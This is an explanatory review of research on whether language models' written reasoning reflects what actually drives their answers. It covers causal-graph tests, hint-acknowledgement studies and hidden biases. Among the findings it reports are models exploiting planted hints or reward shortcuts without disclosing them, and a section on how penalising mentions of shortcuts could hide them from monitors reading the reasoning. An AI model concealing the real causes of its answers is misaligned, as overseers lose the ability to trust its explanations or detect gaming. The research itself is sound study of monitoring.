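Bao and colleagues' own trials, where shuffled steps led models to start again, give the objection some support. The definition of an arrow also supports it, because an arrow runs from C to Y if at least one change to C would change Y. If a model ignores absurd steps but follows plausible ones, a test that uses only absurd steps will miss the arrow.

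For GPT-3.5 on addition, though, the data provide good evidence against this objection. The model got more than a fifth of the sums wrong, so if it used sound steps and repaired bad ones, correct steps should have raised its accuracy. Instead, accuracy went from 0.782 to 0.768. When the correct steps came with a planted wrong answer, accuracy fell to 0.198. A model careful enough to notice a corrupted digit in its working would be unlikely to accept a wrong total with the correct working in front of it. GPT-4 already got every addition right, so correct steps could not raise its accuracy, and its common-cause label remains open to the objection.

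Later experiments looked at what the model writes after the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in otherwise correct solutions to word problems and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue. They sorted the recoveries from the error by hand into open ones, where the model pointed out the mistake, and silent ones. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1, so the altered number clearly affected what they wrote. With the larger error, GPT-4's recoveries were more often open, while the other two models mainly produced more silent ones. So recovery alone doesn't establish that a model ignored its reasoning, or that its explanation was unfaithful.

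Jia and Mu (2026) give the most thorough reply in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, removed everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model therefore had no separate turn in which to solve the problem afresh. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024.

| Task | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Open correction | Error carried into the answer |
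|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Open corrections hardly appear in the GSM8K row, so visible repair does not appear to be the usual reason for a null result. However, the split between silent and open is fragile because it was made by an AI judge whose results depended on the wording of its instructions. Among continuations that avoided the error, the judge's estimate of the silent share ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. Jia and Mu had two people label 500 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the verdicts matched their labels best under the wording that gave 89.2 percent. The wording did not affect the last column.

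That column also suggests that the model relied more on its written reasoning when it was less able to answer without it. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in about 4 percent of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5 percent on a harder arithmetic task. Gemma's 3.9 percent and GPT-3.5's drop to 0.018 come from the same dataset, but the treatments were very different. Jia and Mu altered a single step and left the model room to recover, whereas Bao and colleagues replaced numbers throughout.

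A silent bypass could still be a silent repair, and nobody can tell which from the text. The difference may not matter much to someone reading the reasoning to learn where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts silent correction as a form of unfaithfulness because the answer came from computation that the steps do not mention. On this view, a silent repair may be sensible, but the written steps still do not explain the answer.

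Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made repair harder by also damaging the surrounding text. They measured the ATE of each step on the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with small random errors in all of them. The first effect shows whether the answer depends on the step, and the second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer with little help from the other steps. Their score is the average of the two effects' absolute values. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open model of 2026, about 35 percent of the steps on a set of competition problems scored 0.005 or less. The model could still see the question, however, so a capable enough model could have solved it from scratch.

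All these errors were inserted deliberately, and models may rarely need to correct their own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched unedited reasoning for mistakes that a model had corrected without saying so. It found none except where the model had probably seen the question during training and could have known the answer before it started writing.

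## How training changes the graph, and how far the graph labels can be trusted

Bao and colleagues studied models that predate "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their thinking at length before the steps meant for the user. In September 2025 Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis on five of these newer models to test whether the training method changes a model's graph. They concluded that one method, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, moves models towards the chain I → C → Y. Some of their evidence is good, but their main results are counts of graph labels, and a label can change even when the model has changed little or not at all.

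### Thinking as a fourth variable

Three arrows can point into the answer, Y, when the thinking is a separate variable: one from the instruction (I → Y), one from the thinking (T → Y) and one from the steps (C → Y). Fu and colleagues tested each arrow by changing one variable and holding the other two fixed. They planted a wrong answer in the instruction, or replaced the thinking or the steps with randomised reasoning. They counted a significant effect of either T or C as the arrow from reasoning to answer, which kept the same four graph types. A graph labelled a chain can therefore include an extra arrow from T straight to Y.

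They also wanted to compare models of different accuracy. If corrupted steps take one model from 0.9 to 0 and another from 0.7 to 0, both have lost every correct answer, but the first has the larger ATE. Fu and colleagues therefore divide the effect by the largest effect possible, and call the result the relative average treatment effect, or R-ATE. Since all their treatments should lower accuracy, this comes to

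R-ATE = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

with any rise in accuracy counted as zero. They warn that R-ATEs from different kinds of treatment are not comparable with each other.

Their worked example is DeepSeek-R1 on three-digit multiplication.

| What they changed | Accuracy | R-ATE | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.990 | | |
| Randomised the thinking | 0.988 | 0.2% | No |
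| Randomised the visible steps | 0.652 | 34.1% | Yes |
| Planted a wrong answer | 0.982 | 0.8% | No |

The third row is (0.990 − 0.652) / 0.990 = 34.1 percent. Only the steps have a significant effect, so the graph is a chain. GPT-4's graph is also a chain on this task, but its R-ATE for the steps is 95.3 percent. The chain label therefore covers both a model that loses nearly all its correct answers without good steps and one that keeps about two thirds of them.

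R1 may have kept so many answers by multiplying the numbers again, or by taking the result from its thinking, which was still intact. Changing one variable at a time can't reveal this kind of backup. If the thinking and the steps both contain the correct result and the model needs only one of them, randomising either one alone doesn't change the answer. The experimenter then draws no arrow from either to the answer, although randomising both would ruin it. So the 0.2 percent in the table is weak evidence that R1's thinking has no direct influence on its answer.

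In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the thinking did have a significant effect on Y in four of the six tasks, even with the visible steps held fixed. Since the thinking can also shape the steps, it is probably a common cause of C and Y on those tasks. Anyone can read QwQ's thinking and adjust for it, but if a provider withheld its model's thinking, that thinking would be a hidden confounder for outsiders.

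### Rewards for correct answers

Fu and colleagues compared five ordinary models with five reasoning models, all from 2023 to 2025, on six tasks each. Chains made up 9 of the 30 graphs for ordinary models (30 percent) and 19 of the 30 for reasoning models (63 percent).

Three of the reasoning models were distilled, meaning that they were smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning text of a larger one, R1. Each had three chains, no more than the best ordinary model. R1 and QwQ-32B had five each. Both had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The fairest comparison is between three models that share a 32-billion-parameter base. The instruction-tuned and distilled versions had three chains each and QwQ had five, a difference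 of two tasks.

The reward in this kind of training depends only on the answer, so it isn't obvious why the training should improve the graph. A model gets the same reward whether its right answer came from the steps, from a belief it already had or from a lucky guess. Fu and colleagues suggest that the training teaches models to ignore details that merely tend to accompany a right answer. To measure reliance on such details, they added one or two irrelevant numbers to each of 500 maths problems, such as the values a = 7 and b = −5 in a question about a function f(x). They then calculated how far each model's accuracy fell on the altered problems, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

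They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on maths problems using 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The loss from irrelevant numbers fell from 39 percent to about 17 percent, and the number of chain-type tasks rose from one to four out of six.

Fu and colleagues also ran the training on the untuned base version of the model and pooled the checkpoints from both runs. The change in the number of chains correlated at −0.68 with the change in reliance on irrelevant details (p = 0.065). They call this evidence robust, which seems too strong. The two runs contain only six trained checkpoints, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. A correlation of −0.68 gives p = 0.065 with eight points, so the calculation apparently includes the two starting models, whose changes are zero by definition. The fall from 39 to 17 percent is better evidence and does not depend on the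 graph labels.

### Behind the rise from one chain to four

The R-ATEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after training, give a more mixed picture than the count.

| Task | Effect of randomised steps | Effect of planted answer | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 90.2% to 72.9% | 13.1% to 0% | Full to chain |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% to 39.2% | 11.2% to 1.5% | Full to chain |
| LogiQA | 27.3% to 27.7% | 3.1% to 1.9% | Full to chain |
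| FOLIO | 58.1% to 46.0% | 3.8% to 0% | Chain throughout |
| Multiplication | 72.3% to 72.4% | 6.3% to 9.0% | Full throughout |
| Addition | 69.3% to 93.8% | 7.2% to 20.4% | Full throughout |
| Average | 61.2% to 58.7% | 7.5% to 5.5% | |

On average the effect of the instruction fell by only two points, and the effect of the steps also fell slightly. The planted answer lost nearly all its influence on MATH500 and ProofWriter, which is a real improvement, especially on ProofWriter, since the training problems were all mathematical. LogiQA became a chain after a fall of 1.2 points. On Addition the planted answer became almost three times as harmful. Its effect was even worse after 1,000 training steps, at 58.1 percent, when the number of chains had already risen to three. Addition was never a chain, so these changes did not affect the number of chains.

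In the base model, the average effect of the planted answer over the six tasks fell from 56 to 15 percent, a far larger change than in the instruction-tuned model. But the number of chains went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two. If reinforcement learning does weaken the arrow from instruction to answer, the fall in the planted answer's effect is stronger evidence of it than the rise from one to four chains.

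### How sample size flips a label

FOLIO was labelled a chain before training even though the planted answer had an effect of 3.8 percent. A smaller effect, 3.1 percent, was enough to rule out that label for LogiQA. FOLIO has 204 questions and LogiQA has 600.

Sample size alone can decide whether an arrow appears. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a planted hint turns 8 percent of answers from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 points. McNemar's statistic is then

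with 200 questions: (16 − 6)² / (16 + 6) = 4.5

with 500 questions: (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

The threshold is 6.63, so the first experimenter leaves the arrow out and the second draws it, although the model behaves the same way in both experiments. For given percentages, the statistic is proportional to the number of questions, so any net effect, however small, will produce an arrow if there are enough questions.

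The chain label is particularly vulnerable to this because it requires the reasoning to have a significant effect and the instruction to have none that is detectable. A small sample makes that null result easy to get. FOLIO, the smallest dataset, has more chains than any other task (in seven of the ten models) and no full connections. The task itself may be the reason, but low statistical power would produce the same pattern.

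As in the earlier study, whether an arrow is drawn also depends on how many scores change in each direction. Fu and colleagues drew the arrow for R1 on Addition, where planting a wrong answer lowered accuracy from 0.996 to 0.978, an R-ATE of 1.8 percent. They did not draw it for GPT-4 on FOLIO, where randomising the steps lowered accuracy from 0.686 to 0.637, an R-ATE of 7.1 percent. R1 lost a net 9 answers out of 500 and GPT-4 a net 10 out of 204, so GPT-4's loss was larger in both number and proportion.

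By the formula above, a net loss of 9 is significant only if no more than 11 scores changed in total, and a net loss of 10 is significant unless at least 16 did. R1 initially got only two sums wrong, so at most two scores could change from wrong to right. GPT-4 initially got 64 answers wrong on FOLIO, so up to 64 could. The test therefore detects smaller net losses in a model that starts with few wrong answers than in one that starts with many.

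Because of those nine sums, R1 does not have a chain on Addition, the task where randomising its steps reduced its performance the most (by 72.1 percent). It does have a chain on LogiQA, where randomising the steps reduced its performance by only 8.3 percent.

### The same models with new labels

Fu and colleagues included the four models from the earlier study, and seven of the 24 labels came out differently.

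| Model and task | 2024 label | 2025 label | Significant 2024 results that no longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | Chain | Isolation | Correct steps: +5.2 points |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | Full | Chain | Hint beside correct steps: −6.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, Addition | Full | Chain | Hint beside correct steps: −30.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, Multiplication | Full | Isolation | Correct steps: +18.0; hint beside them: −5.2 |
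| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | Full | Isolation | Correct steps: +35.6; hint beside them: −22.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, ProofWriter | Full | Chain | Hint beside correct steps: −20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, ProofWriter | Full | Common cause | Correct steps: +13.8 |

The models had not changed. GPT-4's accuracies under treatment are identical in the two papers, so the later labels reinterpret the earlier runs. (This also means that GPT-4 and R1 may not have done the same sums. Fu and colleagues describe their addition task as nine-digit, but GPT-4's scores are those it got on six-digit sums.)

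Fu and colleagues changed the set of interventions. They dropped the correct steps and the reworded instructions, and kept only the corrupted steps and the planted answers, both with the model's own reasoning. Leaving out the tests with correct steps is enough to explain all seven changes.

Some of the new labels are plainly worse, because a label based on fewer tests can miss arrows that an earlier one had found. Correct steps raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.552 to 0.908, yet under the reduced tests its answers are labelled as depending on neither the steps nor the instruction. Across the four models, the number of full connections fell from ten to four.

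This problem affects the gap between 30 and 63 percent less than it affects the individual labels, because the ordinary models and the reasoning models were tested with the same kinds of corrupted steps and planted answers. But a model can now be labelled "chain" more easily, since there are fewer chances to detect an effect of the instruction on it.

Treating a rise in accuracy as zero effect also removes arrows from the graph. When GPT-3.5 had two worked examples in its prompt, a planted wrong answer raised its accuracy on multiplication by 6.6 points. Bao and colleagues found the rise significant and drew a full connection, while Fu and colleagues set it to zero and drew a chain, which has no direct arrow from the instruction to the answer. The rise has no obvious explanation, but it is still an effect of the instruction on the answer.

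The relative effect (R-ATE) can also be misleading when a model is nearly always wrong. The base version of Mistral-7B got one of 500 addition problems right, and none with a planted hint, so its R-ATE was 100 percent. Fu and colleagues include that score in the average they use to claim that training on human preferences weakened the instruction's influence. The average drops from 36.9 percent in the base model to 19.7 percent after that training, but without the Addition task it drops only from 24.3 to 23.7 percent.

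### Measuring how strong an arrow is

A simple remedy is to report each effect with its margin of error, without classifying it as significant or not. In the invented example above, the 99 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −11.0 to +1.0 points with 200 questions, and from −8.8 to −1.2 with 500. Both intervals are centred on −5 points, so readers can see that the two experiments agree.

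Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, go further and measure how the model's probabilities change as they restrict which earlier steps it may use. They begin with a graph of the written argument, which a capable language model extracts from the text. In this graph, each step has arrows from a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough, together with the question, to derive it. The answer has such a set too. Write C* for the steps that support the answer, C for all the steps and Q for the question. Two quantities then describe how the answer depends on the steps:

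D₁ = average of log [ P(Y | Q, C) / P(Y | Q, C*) ]

D₂ = average of log [ P(Y | Q, C*) / P(Y | Q) ]

D₂ measures how much the supporting steps help predict the answer, and D₁ measures how much the other steps add. The unfaithfulness of the answer, in the sense of explanation faithfulness, is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 from the question alone, 0.6 with the supporting steps and 0.9 with all the steps. For that one answer, D₁ is ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 and D₂ is ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10, so 27 percent of the answer's dependence on the steps comes from steps outside the stated argument. A version for the whole chain sums the same quantities over every step.

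Liu and colleagues checked the score by creating hidden influences. They gave Qwen3-30B one of its own earlier answers, said that an expert thought it correct, and told the model not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent on one set of maths problems and from 2.9 to 6.2 percent on another, while the score for the whole chain did not rise. A secret outline of the solution mainly raised the whole-chain score, by about one point on the maths problems and by seven points on questions that require combining several facts.

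The score can therefore help to locate a hidden influence within the reasoning, whereas an arrow between C and Y treats all the steps as one block. But it can't replace the test of I → Y, because every probability in it is conditional on the question. If a model gets its answer straight from the question and ignores the steps, D₁ and D₂ are both close to zero, and their ratio means very little.

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the score through training, with modest results. They first trained Qwen3-4B on its own responses that reached the right answer, a simpler method related to the reinforcement learning above. Whole-chain unfaithfulness on maths problems rose from 17.3 to 19.8 percent. Adding a term that favours steps predictable from their stated support left it almost unchanged at 19.7 percent. Also removing the steps that did not lead to the answer lowered it to about 18 percent,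 still no better than before training. On a harder set of problems, training on correct responses alone made no difference, and the combined method lowered unfaithfulness by about one point. Rewarding correct answers may weaken the influence of a planted hint, as Fu and colleagues found, without making the written argument a better account of which steps mattered.

### Training a model towards the chain

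Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to produce the chain deliberately. They call a process faithful if the instruction can influence the answer only through the reasoning:

P(Y | I, C) = P(Y | C)

The method has one part for training and another for use. The training part mixes four kinds of examples, with reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Answer |
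|---|---|---|
| Original | Leads to the right answer | Right |
| Original | Leads to a wrong answer | The same wrong answer |
| Contains a misleading cue | Leads to the right answer | Right |
| Empty | Leads to the right answer | Right |

The first two rows pair one instruction with two different answers, so a model can predict both only by using the reasoning. This strengthens C → Y. The last two rows teach the model to give the same answer however the instruction changes, which weakens I → Y. The first row trains the model to write both the reasoning and the answer. The other rows train it only on the answer, so it practises following bad reasoning but not writing it.

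The second part restricts the model's attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on the internal states it has stored for earlier tokens to produce each new one. While the model writes its answer, CASE sets its attention to the instruction's tokens to zero.

Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their score combines four measures:

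- how often the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning
- how much of the reasoning the model needs before it settles on its answer
- how often the answer changes when the reasoning argues for something else
- how rarely it changes when a different question precedes the same reasoning

CASE scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and question set, on average 37 percent above the best competing method. Its average accuracy was almost the same (74.9 against 74.8 percent).

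Nearly all the gain comes from the attention block. On a set of easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.165 without CASE, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the block alone and 0.646 with both. The test almost guarantees some of this gain. Replacing the reasoning with dots originally changed Llama's answer 4 percent of the time, because the model could still attend to the question. With the block, it could attend only to the dots and the answer options, and its answer changed 61 percent of the time. The block also explains why CASE seems to carry over to new question types. After training on a different dataset, Llama scored 0.614 on the science questions, slightly below its score with the block alone.

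The block removes only part of the arrow from I to Y, because it leaves the options visible in multiple-choice tasks and the statement to be judged visible in true-or-false tasks. On the true-or-false set, swapping the question changed answers more often with CASE than without it, both for Llama (48 percent against 38) and for Qwen3 (37 percent against 20). This may be because the statement stays visible.

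A less visible route also stays open. The model could see the instruction while it wrote the reasoning, so the states it stored for the reasoning's tokens can contain information that the words do not. A belief H that the model formed from the question can reach the answer by this route:

I → H → stored states of C → Y

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the route and count it as part of the reasoning, though a person who can read only the words still cannot see it. Deleting the instruction and having the model answer from the written steps alone would remove the route, but in their experiments this gave lower accuracy and faithfulness than the attention block.

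CASE may also have a drawback that its accuracy figures do not measure. The training described in the second row of the table teaches the model to carry a mistake through to the answer, which discourages the self-correction that complicated the earlier tests of C → Y.

### Penalising what the reasoning mentions

CASE changes how the answer depends on the reasoning. A developer could instead use training to influence the content of the reasoning, for example by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut.

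A small graph shows how this could go wrong. Let H be the model's inclination to take a shortcut on a particular task, C whether its reasoning mentions the shortcut, and Y whether it takes it:

C ← H → Y

A model can reduce a penalty on C by becoming less inclined to take shortcuts, which changes H and therefore Y, or by no longer writing about them, which weakens only H → C. Both changes remove the mention, so the penalty does not specifically encourage the one the developer wants. If the model must write about a shortcut to take it, the graph also has an arrow from C to Y, and suppressing the mention suppresses the shortcut. Without that arrow, the model may take as many shortcuts as before but mention fewer of them.

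Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning depends on H → C, the arrow that such a penalty can weaken.

The tests behind the graph labels could easily miss this kind of damage. A model might still work through a problem in its visible steps, and get the answer wrong whenever an experimenter corrupts them, but leave out a shortcut that also influenced the answer. Its graph would still have an arrow from C to Y, and if planted hints had no effect on the model, the graph would still be labelled a chain.

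## Testing whether explanations name what changed the answer

A shortcut that a model leaves out of its reasoning is hard to find by reading that reasoning. An experimenter who adds the shortcut to the question knows it is there, and can check whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Such tests measure explanation faithfulness. Unlike the experiments with corrupted reasoning, they don't determine whether the written text produced the answer, so they also work on explanations that a model writes after answering.

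### A hidden cause of the answer and the explanation

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a model that reads a question Q, gives an answer Y and then writes an explanation E:

Y := f(Q, H_Y),  E := g(Q, Y, H_E)

H_Y and H_E stand for everything else that affects the answer and the explanation, respectively, such as tendencies the model picked up in training. They may share a factor H, which gives the fork Y ← H → E. For example, a model that tends to judge people favourably might choose the kindest answer and then write a kind justification that never mentions this tendency.

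In one example, an experimenter asks a model whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, wanted (A) to be helpful or (B) to take the credit. The model answers A and explains that staying late was generous, which may or may not be why it chose A. The experimenter then adds one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model switches to B. Adding that word caused the switch, whatever else influences the model's answers. An explanation of the new answer therefore names a real cause if it cites the secrecy, but not if it still cites only generosity.

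The comparison works because H stays the same. A language model can be run with and without the word, with no memory of the other run, and if it always picks the likeliest token, random sampling can't explain a change in its answer. The experimenter therefore sees the word's effect on this particular question without knowing anything about H. A psychologist can't do the same with one person, who will already have seen the question by the second test.

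The experiment doesn't show why the model originally chose A, and it misses influences too weak to change the answer. If "secretly" had raised the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.4, the model would still have answered A, and the test would have recorded no influence.

To score a model over many questions, let F be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer, and M be 1 if the new explanation mentions the word. The score is the correlation between F and M. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 insertions change the answer and 100 do not, and that the model mentions 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. For two yes-or-no variables the correlation is

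(60 × 90 − 40 × 10) / √(100 × 100 × 70 × 130) ≈ 0.52

A model that mentioned all 200 insertions would never omit a real influence, but it would score zero because its mentions would not show which words affected its answer.

### Training a model to name the cause

Cheah and colleagues used the agreement between F and M as a training signal for two small models. They inserted either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the model's answer. In one experiment, they asked the model only whether an insertion had changed its answer, and trained it on the correct yes or no. In the other, they had it write explanations and trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if M equalled F and 0 otherwise.

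| Task after training | Insertion | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the answer changed | Random word | 0.537 | 0.552 |
| Say whether the answer changed | Hint | 0.664 | 0.607 |
| Mention the cause in an explanation | Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Mention the cause in an explanation | Hint | 0.664 | 0.607 |

On the yes-or-no task, the untrained models scored between −0.01 and 0.11. The paper gives identical hint scores for two different tasks, so one pair is probably a copying error, and the random-word scores are safer to rely on. Training on the yes-or-no task did not lead the models to mention the influence when they explained themselves, so recognising an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

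Llama also improved a little on hints after training only on random words, reaching 0.178. It may have learned something more general than "mention the odd adverb", but Qwen showed no such transfer.

Two features of the method make the gains hard to interpret. Cheah and colleagues determined before training which insertions affected the model's answers, and didn't update these labels afterwards. The way the model answered may have changed during training, so some of its rewards may have been for naming words that no longer affected it. They also detected mentions by matching words. An explanation would count as mentioning "secretly" even if it said the word made no difference, but an explanation that said Jordan had hidden the work would not count.

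### Planted hints in the reasoning of newer models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint tests on reasoning models in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, kept the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model acknowledged them less than 2 percent of the time.

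Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One kind only reordered the options. The table shows results for the other five, using two methods to decide whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second began with a keyword search and passed only the unmatched cases to three other models.

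| Hint | Answers that switched to match it | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
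| It comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first set of judgements that models disclose social pressure less than rule-breaking. The second set doesn't support this, since disclosure of the professor moves from second-lowest to highest. A keyword search counts every mention of the professor, even if the chain of thought goes on to argue for the answer on its merits. Claude had to decide whether that argument would have reached the same answer without the professor, which is often impossible to tell from the text alone.

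The low figure for the earlier conversation may have another cause. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and attributed every switch to the hinted answer to the hint. Some models will switch on borderline questions anyway. Reordering the options, which adds no text, produced 186 such switches. If about as many of the 650 were accidental, and none of those counted as disclosed, the disclosure rate among the rest would be 231 out of 464, or about 50 percent. The same correction would raise the rate in the last row only from 79 to 84 percent. Repeating the unhinted question would show how many switches to expect by chance.

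Disclosure rates, as judged by Claude, ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and comparisons across studies mean little unless the hints and judge match.

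A model may disclose a hint in its thinking but not in its final reply. Using keywords alone, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short reply may leave out most of what the thinking contained. Either way, a provider that hides the thinking T also hides most of the disclosures.

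*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions. Wrong hints changed 72 to 82 percent of their answers to the hinted one. Claude acknowledged such hints 51 percent of the time, and the other two almost never did.

Tests that use wrong hints may overstate how often models acknowledge hints in general. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working.

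### Influences that nobody planted

Real influences on a decision may be less conspicuous than a hint about a stolen answer key. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for such influences automatically. For example, a language model reads a few job applications and suggests features that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or knowledge of Spanish. It then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. They report a feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions significantly by McNemar's test and the model making the decisions cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. "Bias" here means any systematic influence, fair or not.

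The tests covered seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, whenever gender or race affected a model's decisions but its explanations didn't mention it, the effect favoured women or Black applicants, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants with better Spanish, by 4 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed between versions of an application. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

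The average effect is well established, but the explanation may still have been faithful in some of the other flipped cases. On 2,500 applications, 3.7 points is a net gain of about 92 approvals. Given the reported p-value of roughly one in a million, McNemar's formula implies about 350 flips, with about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. A general preference for minority religions can't explain the 130. Many of the flips in both directions may be borderline decisions that any small change of wording would have tipped, and an explanation of those decisions that omits religion could be accurate.

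### Comparing all the concepts in a question

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how much each concept in a question influences a model's answer, then compare the results with the concepts cited in the model's explanations. A concept is a feature such as "the candidates' genders" or "the patient's vital signs". A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts and rewrites the question once for each concept, either removing or replacing it. The model under test answers every version 50 times.

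The causal effect of a concept is the distance between the distributions of answers before and after the edit, averaged over the edits if there are several. Matton and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are equal and grows as they separate:

effect = Σ_y P(y | edited question) × ln [ P(y | edited question) / P(y | original question) ]

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates, a man (A) and a woman (B), was better qualified as a nurse. It chose A 26 percent of the time and B 74 percent. After an edit that swapped only their genders, it chose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. For this edit, the effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The model's explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

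The effect that the explanations imply for a concept is how often they present it as a reason. GPT-4o also judges whether they do. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between the measured and implied effects.

Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option.

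| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / cited | GPT-4o: effect / cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Published score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

One can work out the score for GPT-4o by hand. Its effects average 0.233, so they differ from their mean by −0.203, −0.203 and 0.407. The citation rates average 0.333 and differ from it by 0.667, −0.333 and −0.333. Multiplying the pairs and adding gives −0.203. The squared differences add up to 0.248 for the effects and 0.667 for the citations, so the correlation is

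−0.203 / √(0.248 × 0.667) = −0.50

The published score is −0.34 because Matton and colleagues don't trust a correlation based on three points. They use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the questions together and pulls each score towards the average for the dataset. They first rescale the effects and citation rates so that each has the same spread within a question, which makes the slope of a line fitted through them equal to the correlation. Each question's slope β then comes from a common distribution,

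β ~ Normal(μ, 1)

where μ is the average faithfulness over the dataset. A question with little data of its own borrows from the others. GPT-4o's average was 0.56, so its score here moves up from −0.50.

A similar model estimates the effects themselves. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size within a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction.

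Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social stereotypes, including this one, and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90 percent credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, has the highest score on both tasks, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. All three models are also several generations old. Every model scored 0.95 on five social questions whose text determined the answer.

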